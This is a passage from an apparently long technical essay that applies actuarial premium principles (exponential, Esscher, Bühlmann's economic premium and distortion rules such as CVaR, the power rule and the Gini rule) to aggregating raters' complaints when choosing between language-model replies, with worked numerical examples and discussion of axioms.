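We can get the same price by imagining that the panel might not represent users and looking for the least favourable way to reweight it. Let $q_i$ be a new weight for rater $i$, with the weights of all $n$ raters adding up to 1. Then

$$\frac{1}{a}\ln E\big[e^{aL}\big] = \max_q \left\{ \sum_i q_i L_i - \frac{1}{a}\sum_i q_i \ln(n q_i) \right\}$$

The first sum is the mean complaint under the new weights. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the weights are from equal and is zero when every rater has a weight of $1/n$. Without this penalty, the maximum would be reached by putting all the weight on the rater with the largest complaint.

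To see why the two sides are equal, write the expression in braces as

$$\frac{1}{a}\sum_i q_i \ln\left(\frac{e^{aL_i}}{n q_i}\right)$$

The average of a logarithm is never larger than the logarithm of the average, so this can't exceed the exponential price. The two are equal when each weight is proportional to $e^{aL_i}$.

At the break-even, the least favourable weights for B raise the unhappy raters' share from 20% to 30.5%. The mean complaint under these weights is 1.22, and subtracting the penalty of 0.22 gives a price of 1. Reweighting makes no difference to A, because every rater has the same complaint. So a developer who uses $a = 0.141$ acts roughly as if three of the ten raters had disliked B instead of two.

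That is a reasonable precaution with ten raters, since one more or one fewer unhappy rater could easily be due to chance. The formula makes the same adjustment for a thousand raters, so a developer worried only about sampling error should reduce $a$ as the panel grows. A developer who doubts that the panel resembles the users at all doesn't have that reason to reduce $a$.

Zou and colleagues prove the equivalent result for satisfaction, where the least favourable weights give the lowest mean satisfaction after adding the penalty.

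### The Kolm–Pollak function

Welfare economists reached the same formula while studying inequality. *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (Fleurbaey and Zambrano, 2024) describes the Kolm–Pollak social welfare function, which sums $-e^{-\alpha y}$ over people with incomes $y$, where $\alpha$ measures aversion to inequality. If we replace income with a rating $R = 5 - L$, each term becomes $-e^{-5\alpha}e^{\alpha L}$. When $a = \alpha$, the output with the highest welfare therefore has the lowest exponential price.

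City planners also use this function to compare burdens. In *A Scalable Optimization Approach for Equitable Facility Location*, Horton, Logan and colleagues (2024) choose supermarket sites by summarizing residents' travel distances as a single distance that would be just as bad overall if everyone had to travel it. They value the function partly because it satisfies the mirror property, which means that a ranking stays the same whether we measure a good or the corresponding burden.

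Ratings and complaints describe the same opinions, so a method of averaging them needs this property, but some familiar averages lack it. The geometric mean of the ratings is 4 for A and 3.62 for B, which favours A. The geometric mean of the complaints is 1 for A and 0 for B, since a single complaint of 0 makes the whole product 0, and this favours B. The exponential principle chooses the same reply either way, provided the developer reverses the sign of $a$ along with the scale.

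Fleurbaey and Zambrano interpret $\alpha$ by considering two people who start with the same income. However much one of them gains, total welfare falls if the other loses more than $\ln 2/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.141$ this limit is 4.9 points, more than the length of the rating scale, so no rater's loss could reach it. A developer who thinks that no rater should lose more than two points for one other rater's benefit would need $\alpha = 0.35$, which gives B a price of 1.36.

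This protection weakens as more people benefit. When everyone else on a panel of $n$ gains without limit, the last person can lose up to $\ln n/\alpha$, or 6.6 points for ten people at $\alpha = 0.35$. Real gains on a 1-to-5 scale are small, so a panel wouldn't reach these limits. From A to B, eight people gain one point and two lose three, and the gains and losses cancel at $\alpha = 0.141$.

Fleurbaey and Zambrano criticise the function because the limit is the same number of dollars at every income, so someone poor enough can lose everything. The limit is the same because the function is translation invariant. Similarly, a rater who would otherwise give a 3 is no better protected against losing two points than one who would otherwise give a 5.

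### Six axioms for combining rewards

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, brought this approach to language models. They learn a separate reward $r_i$ for each of $N$ raters and combine the rewards using one of two formulas:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i e^{\alpha r_i}\right) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{1}{N\alpha}\sum_i \left(e^{\alpha r_i} - 1\right)$$

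The two formulas always rank replies the same way. If the first gives $V$, the second gives $(e^{\alpha V} - 1)/\alpha$, which rises with $V$ whether $\alpha$ is positive or negative.

Because these are rewards and not complaints, a developer must make $\alpha$ negative to penalize disagreement. At $\alpha = -0.141$, the first formula gives B a value of 4, the same as A. At $\alpha = +0.141$, it gives B 4.36, more than its mean rating of 4.2, so disagreement raises B's value.

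Park and colleagues justify the family with six axioms. Three are monotonicity, the Pigou–Dalton principle and symmetry (also called anonymity). Continuity rules out sudden jumps, and translation independence keeps the ranking the same when rewards shift. Under the sixth, independence of unconcerned agents, raters who score two replies equally can't affect the choice between them.

The variance principle fails this last condition. At $\beta = 0.08$ it ranks A narrowly above B, but if ten more people join the panel and give both replies a 5, it ranks B above A. Under the exponential principle, the new ratings add the same amount to both totals, so the ranking stays the same.

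With at least three raters, a ranking that satisfies continuity, monotonicity, symmetry and independence of unconcerned agents must come from a sum $\sum_i f(r_i)$ with $f$ increasing. If adding the same constant $c$ to every $r_i$ must not change the ranking, then $f(r + c)$ has to equal a positive multiple of $f(r)$ plus a constant. Only linear and exponential functions satisfy this condition. The developer arrives at the exponential formula again, this time without requiring prices to add up or groups to combine.

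Park and colleagues say that only their formula satisfies all six axioms, but they don't restrict $\alpha$. The Pigou–Dalton principle, in the strict form they intend, rules out positive values of $\alpha$, which reward spread, and also zero, which ignores it. Their printed version of the principle mistakenly keeps the gap between two raters' rewards constant, when a transfer should keep their total constant.

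A second problem is that their appendix writes the shift in the translation axiom as a vector, which allows a different shift for each rater. Suppose two raters give one reply the scores (1, 5) and another reply (2, 4). Raising the first rater's scores by 3 changes these to (4, 5) and (5, 4). By symmetry the replies are now equally good, so under the vector version they must have been equally good before the shift. But the Pigou–Dalton principle prefers the second reply. No rule can satisfy symmetry, the Pigou–Dalton principle and the vector version together, so the axiom has to mean one shift common to all raters.

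Economists had known about the difference for decades. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) considered rankings that require people's utilities to share a unit but not a zero point. If such a ranking also satisfies anonymity and the Pareto condition, and other options don't affect how it compares two options, it must rank by the plain sum of utilities. Without anonymity, the sum could give people different weights. The case for an exponential loading, like Shirali and colleagues' argument for averaging, therefore depends on whether the raters share a zero point.

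### Resetting $a$ when the scale changes

The main weakness of the exponential principle is that it isn't positively homogeneous, so the developer must reset $a$ whenever the scale changes. Switching to a 1-to-100 scale lowers the break-even $a$ from 0.141 to 0.0057.

If the developer forgets this and uses $a = 0.141$ on the longer scale, B's price is 87.5 against 24.75 for A. The developer would also reject a reply that almost everyone gave full marks if more than about three raters in 100,000 gave it the lowest score, whereas the original setting required more than 20%. According to Beiglböck and colleagues, the mean and the maximum are the only members of the exponential family that are convex and positively homogeneous, so no intermediate setting avoids the problem.

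One remedy is to calculate $a$ from the data. *Electric Vehicles Limit Equitable Access to Essential Services During Blackouts* (2024) uses the Kolm–Pollak formula and sets its parameter to

$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_i x_i}{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\varepsilon$$

where the $x_i$ are the data and $\varepsilon$ is a number without units, typically between 1 and 2 in size. Multiplying the data by $c$ divides $\kappa$ by $c$, as it should. For the twenty complaints about A and B together, $\varepsilon = 1$ gives $a = 0.43$, well above the break-even. But if we put the ratings into the same formula instead of the complaints, we get 0.23. The developer should therefore calculate the parameter once, from a large set of complaints, and then keep it fixed. Recalculating it for each reply would also break translation invariance and additivity.

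Reward models make the choice of unit harder. Zou and colleagues point out that adding a constant to every reward leaves the exponential loading unchanged. They call this desirable because learned rewards are often identifiable only up to an affine transformation, meaning that the model fits the data equally well if the rewards are shifted or their unit is changed. But changing the unit can change which option the exponential principle favors. At $a = 0.1$, B's premium is 0.94 and A's is 1, so the principle favors B. If another reward model gives the same scores multiplied by two, B's premium is 2.19 and A's is 2, so it favors A.

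If the developer fixes the Bradley–Terry formula, comparisons also determine the unit, and only the shift is free. Zou and colleagues' remark is then enough if new raters choose as consistently as the old ones. Zou and colleagues tune their parameter on held-out data, which adapts it to the scale of that data. When they combine several reward models, they also rescale the scores separately for each prompt. This makes the models' scales comparable, but the unit then depends on the candidate replies, so the same $a$ can represent different aversions to disagreement on different prompts.

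## The Esscher principle

The exponential price is a mean complaint under pessimistic weights, minus a penalty for how far those weights are from equal. The Esscher principle keeps the weights and drops the penalty:

$$H[L] = \frac{E\big[L e^{hL}\big]}{E\big[e^{hL}\big]}$$

Each rater's weight is proportional to $e^{hL}$, where $h > 0$ determines how much more the larger complaints count. Actuaries call this reweighting the Esscher transform, after the Swedish actuary Fredrik Esscher.

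Reply A has a price of 1 for every $h$, because all its complaints are 1. For reply B, a rater who gave a 1 has $e^{4h}$ times the weight of a rater who gave a 5, so the price is

$$\frac{4 \times 0.2\,e^{4h}}{0.8 + 0.2\,e^{4h}}$$

This equals 1 when $e^{4h} = 4/3$, or $h \approx 0.072$. The two unhappy raters then have 25% of the weight instead of 20%. To choose A, a developer has to believe that an unhappy rater should count at least a third more than a happy one.

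The price lies between the mean complaint and the largest one, because it is a weighted average whose weights rise with the complaint. Sendov, Wang and Zitikis (2010), in *Log-supermodularity of weight functions and the loading monotonicity of weighted insurance premiums*, study a family of premiums that allows increasing weights other than $e^{hL}$, and give a condition under which the price never falls as the setting rises. Exponential weights meet this condition and are the only weights in the family that make the price translation invariant. Adding one point to every complaint multiplies every weight by $e^h$, which cancels, so the price rises by one point. Other weights can give odd prices for ratings. With $1 - e^{-L/\lambda}$, which actuaries also use, a fully satisfied rater has zero weight, so B's price is 4, the same as if all ten raters had hated it.

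### How it relates to the exponential price

Let $K(h) = \ln E[e^{hL}]$. Its slope is

$$K'(h) = \frac{E\big[L e^{hL}\big]}{E\big[e^{hL}\big]}$$

which is the Esscher price. When complaints about two replies are independent, the $K$ of the total is the sum of the separate $K$s. The slopes then add up too, so the Esscher principle is additive for independent replies. For two replies like B and a panel of 100, with $h = 0.072$, the price of the total is 2.00 if the upset groups are independent, 1.88 if different people are upset and 2.46 if the same people are. These are almost the same as the exponential prices.

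The exponential price at $a$ is $K(a)/a$. Since $K(0) = 0$, we can write it as

$$\frac{K(a)}{a} = \frac{1}{a}\int_0^a K'(h)\,dh$$

The exponential price at $a$ is the average of the Esscher prices for $h$ from 0 to $a$. The Esscher price at $a$ is higher because it is the largest of those prices. At 0.141, for example, B's exponential price is 1 and its Esscher price is 1.22. Bühlmann (1980), in *An Economic Premium Principle*, approximates the exponential price at $a$ by the Esscher price at the midpoint, $a/2$. The approximation is close in the running example, where half of 0.141 is about 0.070 and the Esscher break-even is 0.072.

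The Esscher principle isn't iterative, though the difference can be small. If we put both of B's unhappy raters in the same group of five and price the groups separately and then together, the break-even price rises from 1 to about 1.005.

The slope of $K'$ is the variance of the complaints under the Esscher weights. At $h = 0$ the weights are equal and this is the ordinary variance, so for small $h$

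$$H[L] \approx E[L] + h\,\text{Var}[L]$$

The setting $h$ therefore corresponds to $\beta$ in the variance principle, where the break-even value was 0.078. The exponential loading is half as large at the same setting because it averages the Esscher loading over settings from 0, where the loading is zero, up to $h$.

### De Vylder's counterexample

Zehnwirth (1981), in *The Esscher Premium Principle*, objected that the loss function behind the Esscher principle treats an error of 10 on a claim of 100 as worse than an error of 10 on a claim of 1. He added that insurers would choose a small $h$ in practice, which would make the premium almost the same as an established one based on past claims. Gerber (1981), in a comment on *The Esscher Premium Principle*, replied that however small $h$ is, some risk has a substantial loading.

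Neither argument applies well to ratings. A developer may have good reason to worry more about errors on unhappy raters. And complaints between 0 and 4 have a variance of at most 4, even after reweighting, so the loading is at most $4h$, which is small when $h$ is small.

Gerber's comment has its own slip, giving the loading for small $h$ as $\frac{h}{2}\text{Var}[L]$, which is the formula for the exponential principle. At $h = 0.01$, B's loading is 0.026, which matches $h\,\text{Var}[L] = 0.01 \times 2.56$ and is twice what the printed formula gives.

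The comment's most damaging point is a counterexample that Gerber credits to the actuary De Vylder. In it, claims of 0, $z$ and 1 are equally likely, and the premium can fall as $z$ rises. On a 1-to-5 scale, we can take three raters with complaints of 0, $z$ and 4. At $h = 0.75$, the results are:

| Middle rater's score | Complaint $z$ | Middle rater's weight | Weight of the rater with complaint 4 | Price |
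|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5% | 91% | 3.64 |
| 4 | 1 | 9% | 87% | 3.55 |
| 3 | 2 | 18% | 79% | 3.49 |
| 2 | 3 | 31% | 66% | 3.56 |
| 1 | 4 | 49% | 49% | 3.90 |

When the middle rater's score drops from 5 to 4, the price falls from 3.64 to 3.55, even though no rater is more satisfied. Even a drop from 5 to 2 makes the reply look better. The lower score increases the middle rater's complaint, which raises the price, but it also takes weight away from the one rater who is more dissatisfied, which lowers the price. The second effect is larger until $z$ reaches about 2.2.

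### The safe range for h

To find the settings that avoid this, let $x_i$ be rater $i$'s complaint and $w_i$ that rater's share of the weight, and raise $x_i$ slightly. By the quotient rule,

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial x_i} = w_i\big(1 + h(x_i - H)\big)$$

The first term is the direct effect of a larger complaint, and the second is the effect of the change in weights. Increasing a rater's complaint lowers the price if the complaint is more than $1/h$ below the price. In the counterexample, $1/h$ is 1.33 and the price is 3.64, so any rater with a complaint under 2.30 can lower the price by becoming less satisfied.

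Suppose complaints range from 0 to $m$. The price is at most $m$, so no complaint can be more than $m$ below it. If $h \leq 1/m$, the derivative is therefore never negative. If $h > 1/m$, consider a panel in which one rater has no complaint and everyone else has a complaint of $m$. As the panel grows, the price approaches $m$, and eventually the satisfied rater is more than $1/h$ below it. The Esscher principle is thus monotone for panels of every size exactly when

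$$h \leq \frac{1}{m}$$

On a 1-to-5 scale, the limit on $h$ is 0.25, well above the break-even of 0.072. For a panel of ten, the limit is slightly higher, about 0.26. On a 1-to-100 scale, it is about 0.010, because the principle isn't positively homogeneous, so $h$ has to shrink as the scale grows.

The exponential price has no such limit. Its derivative is $w_i$, because the exponential weights maximize the weighted mean minus the penalty. A small change in the weights around that maximum has no first-order effect, so only the direct effect of the larger complaint remains. The Esscher price omits the penalty, so changes in the weights affect it too.

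How much can a developer protect a minority within the safe range? If some raters give a reply a 1 and the rest give it a 5, while everyone gives the alternative a 4, the alternative wins once the unhappy share exceeds

$$\frac{1}{1 + 3e^{4h}}$$

At $h = 0.25$ this share is about 11%, compared with 18% for the variance principle at its own limit. The developer would need $h = 0.275$, just outside the safe range, to protect an unhappy 10%, and $h = 0.87$ to protect an unhappy 1%.

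The same method shows that every Pigou–Dalton transfer lowers the Esscher price if $h \leq 2/m$, which is 0.5 here. When $h$ is between 0.25 and 0.5, the price therefore still falls with every such transfer, but it can also fall when one rater becomes worse off and nobody becomes better off.

Researchers in reinforcement learning met a related problem when averaging the estimated values of different actions. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2016) compares the Esscher formula, known in that field as the Boltzmann softmax, with the exponential formula, there named mellowmax. The exponential formula's output never changes by more than the largest change in an input, while the Esscher formula can magnify small changes. In a two-state example, this magnification made a standard learning algorithm jump between two sets of estimates without settling,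 whereas the exponential formula guarantees a single solution.

Errors in ratings can grow in the same way. In the first row of the table, suppose the complaint of 4 falls by 0.01 and the two complaints of 0 each rise by 0.01. The price falls by 0.013, which is more than any complaint changed. This can't happen within the safe range, because the derivatives there are all non-negative and add up to 1.

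### Bühlmann's economic premium

Bühlmann arrived at the Esscher principle from a model of a market, and in that model the failure of monotonicity doesn't occur. The participants are customers, insurers and reinsurers with exponential utility functions. Each starts with some risk of its own, and they trade contracts that pay out in particular events. In equilibrium, everyone holds the best contract available at the going prices, and the payments in each event cancel out across the market. A contract that pays $X$ then costs

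$$\frac{E\big[X e^{aZ}\big]}{E\big[e^{aZ}\big]}$$

where $Z$ is the total loss in the market. The parameter $a$ comes from the participants' risk tolerances, which are the reciprocals of their individual aversion parameters. Their sum is $1/a$.

The weights now depend on the market's losses, not the contract's own payout. Insurance against a hurricane costs more than insurance that pays the same amount with the same probability in a calm year, because a hurricane also causes losses for many others. If $X$ is independent of the rest of the market's losses, $Z - X$, the factor $e^{a(Z-X)}$ cancels. Only $e^{aX}$ remains, which gives the Esscher principle with $h = a$.

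With raters, the random event is the draw of one person from the panel, and $Z$ can be that person's total complaint about the system across many replies. The Esscher premium of a reply is then $E[L e^{aZ}]/E[e^{aZ}]$, which gives more weight to raters whom the system has already served badly.

Suppose two of the ten raters have a total complaint of 10 so far and the other eight have a total of 2. With $a = 0.1$, each badly served rater has $e^{0.8}$, or about 2.2, times the weight of each of the others. B's price depends on whom it upsets:

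| The two raters upset by B | Price of B |
|---|---|
| Both badly served | 1.43 |
| One badly served, one well served | 1.04 |
| Both well served | 0.64 |

A's price is 1 in every case, so the developer chooses B only in the last row, where B's price is below its mean complaint of 0.8. The loading is negative there because the burden falls on people who have had little to complain about. Unlike the Esscher premium, the economic premium can therefore be less than the mean, and it depends on who is dissatisfied. It still treats raters with the same total equally.

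In return, as long as $Z$ is fixed, the price is linear in the complaints, so the price of two replies together is the sum of their separate prices, whichever raters they upset. Requiring this additivity ruled out any loading for an anonymous rule, because five replies like B that each upset a different pair of raters had to be priced at 0.8 each. Here one of the five is priced at 1.43 and the other four at 0.64 each, for the same total of 4.

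The economic premium is also monotone for every $a$. If rater $i$'s complaint about a reply rises by one point, the price rises by that rater's weight, which is positive and fixed. In De Vylder's example, monotonicity failed because the weights depended on the reply being priced, so the middle rater's larger complaint changed them. The failure disappears when the weights are set independently of the reply.

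### A marginal price

The economic premium is also what a developer would charge if the real aim were to keep the exponential price of each person's total complaint low. Let that objective be

$$W(Z) = \frac{1}{a}\ln E\big[e^{aZ}\big]$$

Now suppose the system gives a new reply a small fraction $t$ of the time, which adds $tL$ to the totals. The rate at which the objective rises is

$$\frac{d}{dt} W(Z + tL)\Big|_{t=0} = \frac{E\big[L e^{aZ}\big]}{E\big[e^{aZ}\big]}$$

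This is the economic premium, so it measures the marginal cost of using the reply more often. If all raters already bear the same total burden, their weights are equal and the marginal cost is the plain mean, so a loading appears only when their burdens differ.

The marginal price is an approximation for larger changes. If the system adds B in full and B upsets the two badly served raters, $W$ rises by 1.62, not 1.43, because their weights increase with their totals. If B upsets two well served raters, $W$ rises by 0.76. Adding A raises $W$ by 1, so in this example the marginal price and the exact change lead to the same choice between A and B.

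Training usually proceeds by small steps, so a marginal price is the right measure. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) trains models on the exponential objective, with data points in place of raters. The gradient, which gives the direction of each training step, is an average of the individual points' gradients, weighted by $e^{t \times \text{loss}}$, where $t$ is the paper's symbol for the aversion parameter. A developer who applied this method to raters' total complaints would use the economic premium's weights at every step and update them as the model changed. In the paper's experiments, training took at most two to three times as long as ordinary training on the average loss.

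The weights don't have to be exponential. *A decomposition of general premium principles into risk and deviation* derives the marginal price for any smooth, non-decreasing loss function $\ell$, with weights proportional to its slope $\ell'(Z)$. Bühlmann, in *The General Economic Premium Principle*, extends the market model to other risk-averse utility functions. A developer could therefore keep the weights equal up to some level of total complaint and raise them only above it, so that the premium counts occasional disappointments at face value and gives repeated ones extra weight.

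Any version based on totals is sensitive to strict raters, whose extra complaints accumulate. Over 100 replies, someone who scores everything one point lower than an otherwise identical rater has a total complaint 100 points higher. With $a = 0.1$, the stricter rater counts $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as much. In Bühlmann's market, $a$ falls as more participants join and add their risk tolerance, but a developer has to lower it deliberately as replies accumulate. One way is to replace each rater's total with their average complaint per reply. The stricter rater then counts only 1.1 times as much, and raters who have scored different numbers of replies become comparable.

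## Distortion principles

Under the economic premium, a rater with a long record of complaints can get thousands of times the weight of anyone else. A distortion principle prevents this by setting weights according to rank. The most dissatisfied rater gets one fixed weight and the next most dissatisfied gets another, regardless of the size of their complaints.

The formula comes from another way of writing the mean. For complaints that are never negative,

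$$E[L] = \int_0^\infty P(L > x)\,dx$$

With whole-number ratings, this adds the share of raters whose complaint is at least 1, the share whose complaint is at least 2, and so on. A distortion principle adjusts each share before adding them up:

$$H[L] = \int_0^\infty g\big(P(L > x)\big)\,dx$$

The distortion function $g$ increases from $g(0) = 0$ to $g(1) = 1$. For example, if $g(0.2) = 0.25$, a complaint from 20% of raters counts as if it came from 25%. If $g(s) = s$ everywhere, the price is the plain mean.

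All ten complaints about reply A are 1, so A's price is $g(1) = 1$. For reply B, the fraction of raters with a complaint above $x$ is 0.2 for every $x$ below 4, so B's price is $4g(0.2)$. The developer therefore chooses A whenever $g(0.2)$ exceeds 0.25, regardless of $g$'s other values.

For a panel of $n$ raters, sort the complaints from largest to smallest and call them $L_{(1)}, L_{(2)}, \ldots, L_{(n)}$. Between $L_{(i+1)}$ and $L_{(i)}$, exactly $i$ raters have a larger complaint, so that stretch adds $g(i/n)\,(L_{(i)} - L_{(i+1)})$ to the price. Collecting the terms for each complaint gives

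$$H[L] = \sum_{i=1}^n \left[g\!\left(\frac{i}{n}\right) - g\!\left(\frac{i-1}{n}\right)\right] L_{(i)}$$

The square brackets contain the weight for rank $i$. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. If one rater's complaint rises, the price can't fall, so distortion principles are monotone at every setting and, unlike the variance and Esscher principles, don't need to be restricted to a safe range.

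### CVaR, the power rule and the Gini rule

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average complaint among the most dissatisfied fraction $q$ of raters. Its distortion function is $g(s) = \min(s/q, 1)$. For B, the most dissatisfied 80% are the two unhappy raters and six of the happy ones. The average complaint among these eight is $8/8 = 1$, so $q = 0.8$ is the break-even. Pichler (2013), in *Premiums And Reserves, Adjusted By Distortions*, calls CVaR the conditional tail expectation and describes it as the most important distorted premium.

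The power rule uses $g(s) = s^r$ with $r$ between 0 and 1. Actuaries call it the proportional hazard transform, because raising $s$ to the power $r$ multiplies the hazard rate by $r$. B's break-even solves $0.2^r = 0.25$, which gives $r \approx 0.861$. In *Premium Calculation by Transforming the Layer Premium Density*, Wang (1996) compared seven families of distortion functions and preferred this one, because only its percentage loading grows without limit as losses become rarer.

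The Gini rule, which Denneberg proposed for reinsurance, uses $g(s) = s + \theta s(1-s)$ with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. Its price is

$$H[L] = E[L] + \frac{\theta}{2}\,E|L - L'|$$

where $L$ and $L'$ are the complaints of two raters drawn independently from the panel. Economists divide half the average gap by the mean to get the Gini coefficient of inequality. For B, two draws differ by 4 with probability 0.32, so half the average gap is 0.64 and the break-even is $\theta = 0.3125$.

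At $\theta = 1$, the Gini price is the expected value of the larger of the two complaints. Escobar and Pflug (2018), in *The distortion principle for insurance pricing*, prove a general version, in which $g(s) = 1 - (1-s)^k$ gives the expected largest complaint among $k$ random raters. A developer using the Gini rule at B's break-even acts as if a second rater were consulted 31% of the time and, in those cases, only the larger complaint counted.

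At their break-even settings, the three rules divide the weight among ten raters as follows:

| Rank, most dissatisfied first | CVaR, worst 80% | Power, $r = 0.861$ | Gini, $\theta = 0.3125$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 13.8% | 12.8% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 11.2% | 12.2% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 9.6% | 10.3% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 9.0% | 8.4% |
| 10 | 0% | 8.7% | 7.2% |

The first two ranks have 25% of the weight under each rule, but the rules differ on other replies. Reply D, with four complaints of 2 and six of 0, has the same mean as B but less spread. The power rule prices it at 0.91 and the Gini rule at 0.95. CVaR prices it at 1.00, the same as B, because it weights the worst 80% equally and all the complaints fall within that group. Denneberg's rule based on distance from the median also gives B and D the same price, because when fewer than half the raters complain, it just multiplies the mean by a constant.

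The rules also differ in how small a minority they can protect. Suppose again that one reply gets only 1s and 5s, while everyone gives the alternative a 4. To reject the first reply when just over 10% of raters give it a 1, a developer needs CVaR at the worst 40% or a power rule with $r = 0.60$. The Gini rule can't do this, because even at $\theta = 1$ it accepts the reply until 13% of raters give it a 1.

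For an unhappy 1% of raters, CVaR uses the worst 4% and the power rule uses $r = 0.30$. CVaR then leaves out the other 96% of raters, so it prices B at 4, the same as a reply that everyone hated. The power rule prices B at 2.46.

A developer can also set the weights directly. Escobar and Pflug report a schedule used by a large reinsurer. It multiplies the probability of outcomes in the lowest 85% by about 0.84 and the probability of those in the top 0.4% by about 15. With this schedule, B's price is about 1.3, so the developer would choose A.

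### The axioms behind the formula

*Axiomatic Characterization of Insurance Prices* (Wang, Young and Panjer, 1997) derives the distortion form from four axioms about prices in a competitive market: dependence on the distribution alone, monotonicity, comonotone additivity and continuity. For whole-number ratings, a short derivation shows what each axiom contributes.

If each complaint is either 0 or 1 and the price depends only on the distribution of complaints, then the price depends only on the share $s$ of raters who complain, so we can call it $g(s)$. By monotonicity, $g$ never decreases as more raters complain.

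We can divide larger complaints into one-point layers, as before. A rater in a higher layer is also in every lower one, so the layers are comonotone. Comonotone additivity then gives

$$H[L] = g\big(P(L \geq 1)\big) + g\big(P(L \geq 2)\big) + g\big(P(L \geq 3)\big) + g\big(P(L \geq 4)\big)$$

which is the distortion formula for whole-number complaints. We also need $g(1) = 1$, so that a reply that everyone marks down by one point costs exactly 1.

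Continuity extends the formula to losses with no upper limit. *On Optimal Reinsurance Policy with Distortion Risk Measures and Premiums* (2014) states the axiom as two conditions. The price of a loss capped at $d$ must approach the full price as $d$ grows, and the price of the part above $d$ must approach the full price as $d$ shrinks to zero. Complaints on a five-point scale are already capped, so a developer doesn't need this axiom. *Distortion Risk Measures and Elicitability* (Wang and Ziegel, 2014) gives a version for bounded losses that replaces continuity with translation invariance.

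The 1997 theorem assumes that the insurer's risks include, for every probability, a loss that equals 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise. The prices of these losses define $g$. Wu and Wang (2003), in *On Characterization of Distortion Premium Principle*, generalized the theorem by removing this assumption. Without it, the other axioms allow a different $g$ for each risk, so Wu and Wang strengthened the continuity axiom to get a single $g$. Their version requires that if two sequences of risks approach the same distribution, their prices approach the same limit.

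They also prove that comonotone additivity implies positive homogeneity. Any reply is comonotone with itself, so $H[2L] = 2H[L]$. The same argument works for every whole-number multiple and then every fractional one, and monotonicity extends the result to irrational multiples.

### From Yaari's theory of choice to insurance

In 1987, the economist Menahem Yaari proposed a theory of choice that uses this formula. Under expected utility, a cautious person values each extra dollar less than the one before and takes probabilities at face value. In Yaari's "dual theory," a cautious person values every dollar equally and adjusts the probabilities instead.

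The two theories differ in one axiom. In expected utility theory, someone who prefers gamble $V$ to gamble $W$ must also prefer a coin toss between $V$ and a third gamble to one between $W$ and the third gamble. Yaari replaced the coin toss with a blend of the payouts, such as half of each, and applied the axiom only to comonotone gambles. A developer who adopts a distortion rule with a loading therefore rejects the second premise of Harsanyi's argument, that the developer ranks gambles by an expected value.

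Yaari's formula values gains, so Wang converts it for losses. If $h$ adjusts the probabilities of gains, then $g(s) = 1 - h(1-s)$ adjusts those of losses. A cautious person's $h$ is convex and their $g$ is concave. The same conversion applies to ratings. If a developer puts B's ratings into the power rule without converting them first, the result is $1 + 4 \times 0.8^{0.861} = 4.30$. This is above the mean rating of 4.2, so it rewards disagreement.

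Denneberg introduced distortion principles to actuaries in 1990. Denneberg found that, of the premium rules actuaries had studied until then, only the mean and the maximum had a non-negative loading, never exceeded the largest claim, and were translation invariant and positively homogeneous. Denneberg also stated that any rule with these and four further properties must be a distortion principle, so Wang, Young and Panjer's contribution was to shorten the list of properties. Wang and Ziegel trace the underlying mathematics to Greco in 1982 and Schmeidler in 1986.

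### Why compound risks lead to the power rule

Wang, Young and Panjer add a fifth axiom for compound risks, where a claim may or may not occur and has a size if it does. The axiom requires that pricing the size first and then the occurrence gives the same result as pricing both at once.

Suppose half of users open an optional section of a reply, and 40% of those who open it have a complaint of 4. Overall, 20% of users have that complaint, so the direct price is $4g(0.2)$. In two stages, the price among those who open the section is $4g(0.4)$, and allowing for the chance of opening it makes this $4g(0.4)g(0.5)$. For the two to agree for all probabilities $p$ and $q$, we need

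$$g(pq) = g(p)\,g(q)$$

The only continuous increasing functions with this property are power functions, $g(s) = s^r$. At $r = 0.861$, the direct and staged prices are both 1.00. CVaR over the worst 80% gives a direct price of 1.00 and a staged price of 1.25.

This is a limited form of iterativity, because it depends on the users who don't open the section having no complaint. The power rule isn't iterative in general. Suppose three of ten raters have a complaint of 4 and the rest have none, with one of the three in the first group of five and two in the second. Pricing all ten raters together gives 1.42, while pricing each group and then pricing the two results gives 1.45.

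*Implementation of PH-Transforms in Ratemaking* (Wang, 1997) uses the two stages to apply different settings to claim frequency and size. In one example, an insurer expects two liability claims averaging 50,000 dollars each. With $r = 0.7$ for the number of claims and $r = 0.8$ for their size, the premium is 209,640 dollars, about twice the expected total. A developer with good data on how many users open the section but only a small panel to judge it could use $r = 1$ for the number of users and $r = 0.861$ for the panel's judgments, which lowers the price to 0.91.

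### Why $g$ should be concave

A concave $g$ rises steeply at first and then flattens. Since it starts at 0 and ends at 1, it never falls below the diagonal, so $g(s) \geq s$. The premium for each layer of complaints is therefore at least that layer's mean, so the loading can't be negative.

Subadditivity depends on the rank weights. If $g$ is concave, the weights never increase from the most dissatisfied rater to the least. Matching the largest weight with the largest complaint, the second largest with the second, and so on gives the highest total that any matching can produce. The price is therefore the worst case over all ways of handing out the same weights:

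$$H[L] = \max_{\pi} \sum_i w_{\pi(i)} L_i$$

where $\pi$ assigns the weights $w$ to the raters. When we price two replies together, a single assignment has to serve for both. It can't give either reply more than that reply's own worst case, so the joint price can't exceed the sum of the separate prices. If the replies are comonotone, one assignment is the worst for both, and the prices add up exactly.

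A Pigou–Dalton transfer moves some complaint from a larger weight to a smaller or equal one, so the price can't rise. Under the power and Gini rules, the weights fall at every rank, so every transfer lowers the price. The proof is harder for general losses. In *On Stop-Loss Order and the Distortion Pricing Principle*, Hürlimann (1998) found a false inequality in Wang's proof that the price respects stop-loss order, and replaced it with a new proof.

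*Dynamic Reinsurance in Discrete Time Minimizing the Insurer's Cost of Capital* (2020) states that a distortion rule is subadditive only if $g$ is concave. Value-at-risk, a quantile that banks often use, is not subadditive. Suppose the price is the smallest complaint that at most 25% of raters exceed. B then has a price of 0, which is less than its mean. Two replies like B that upset different people each have a price of 0, but 40% of raters have a total complaint of 4, so the price of the pair is 4.

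### Units, ranks and strict raters

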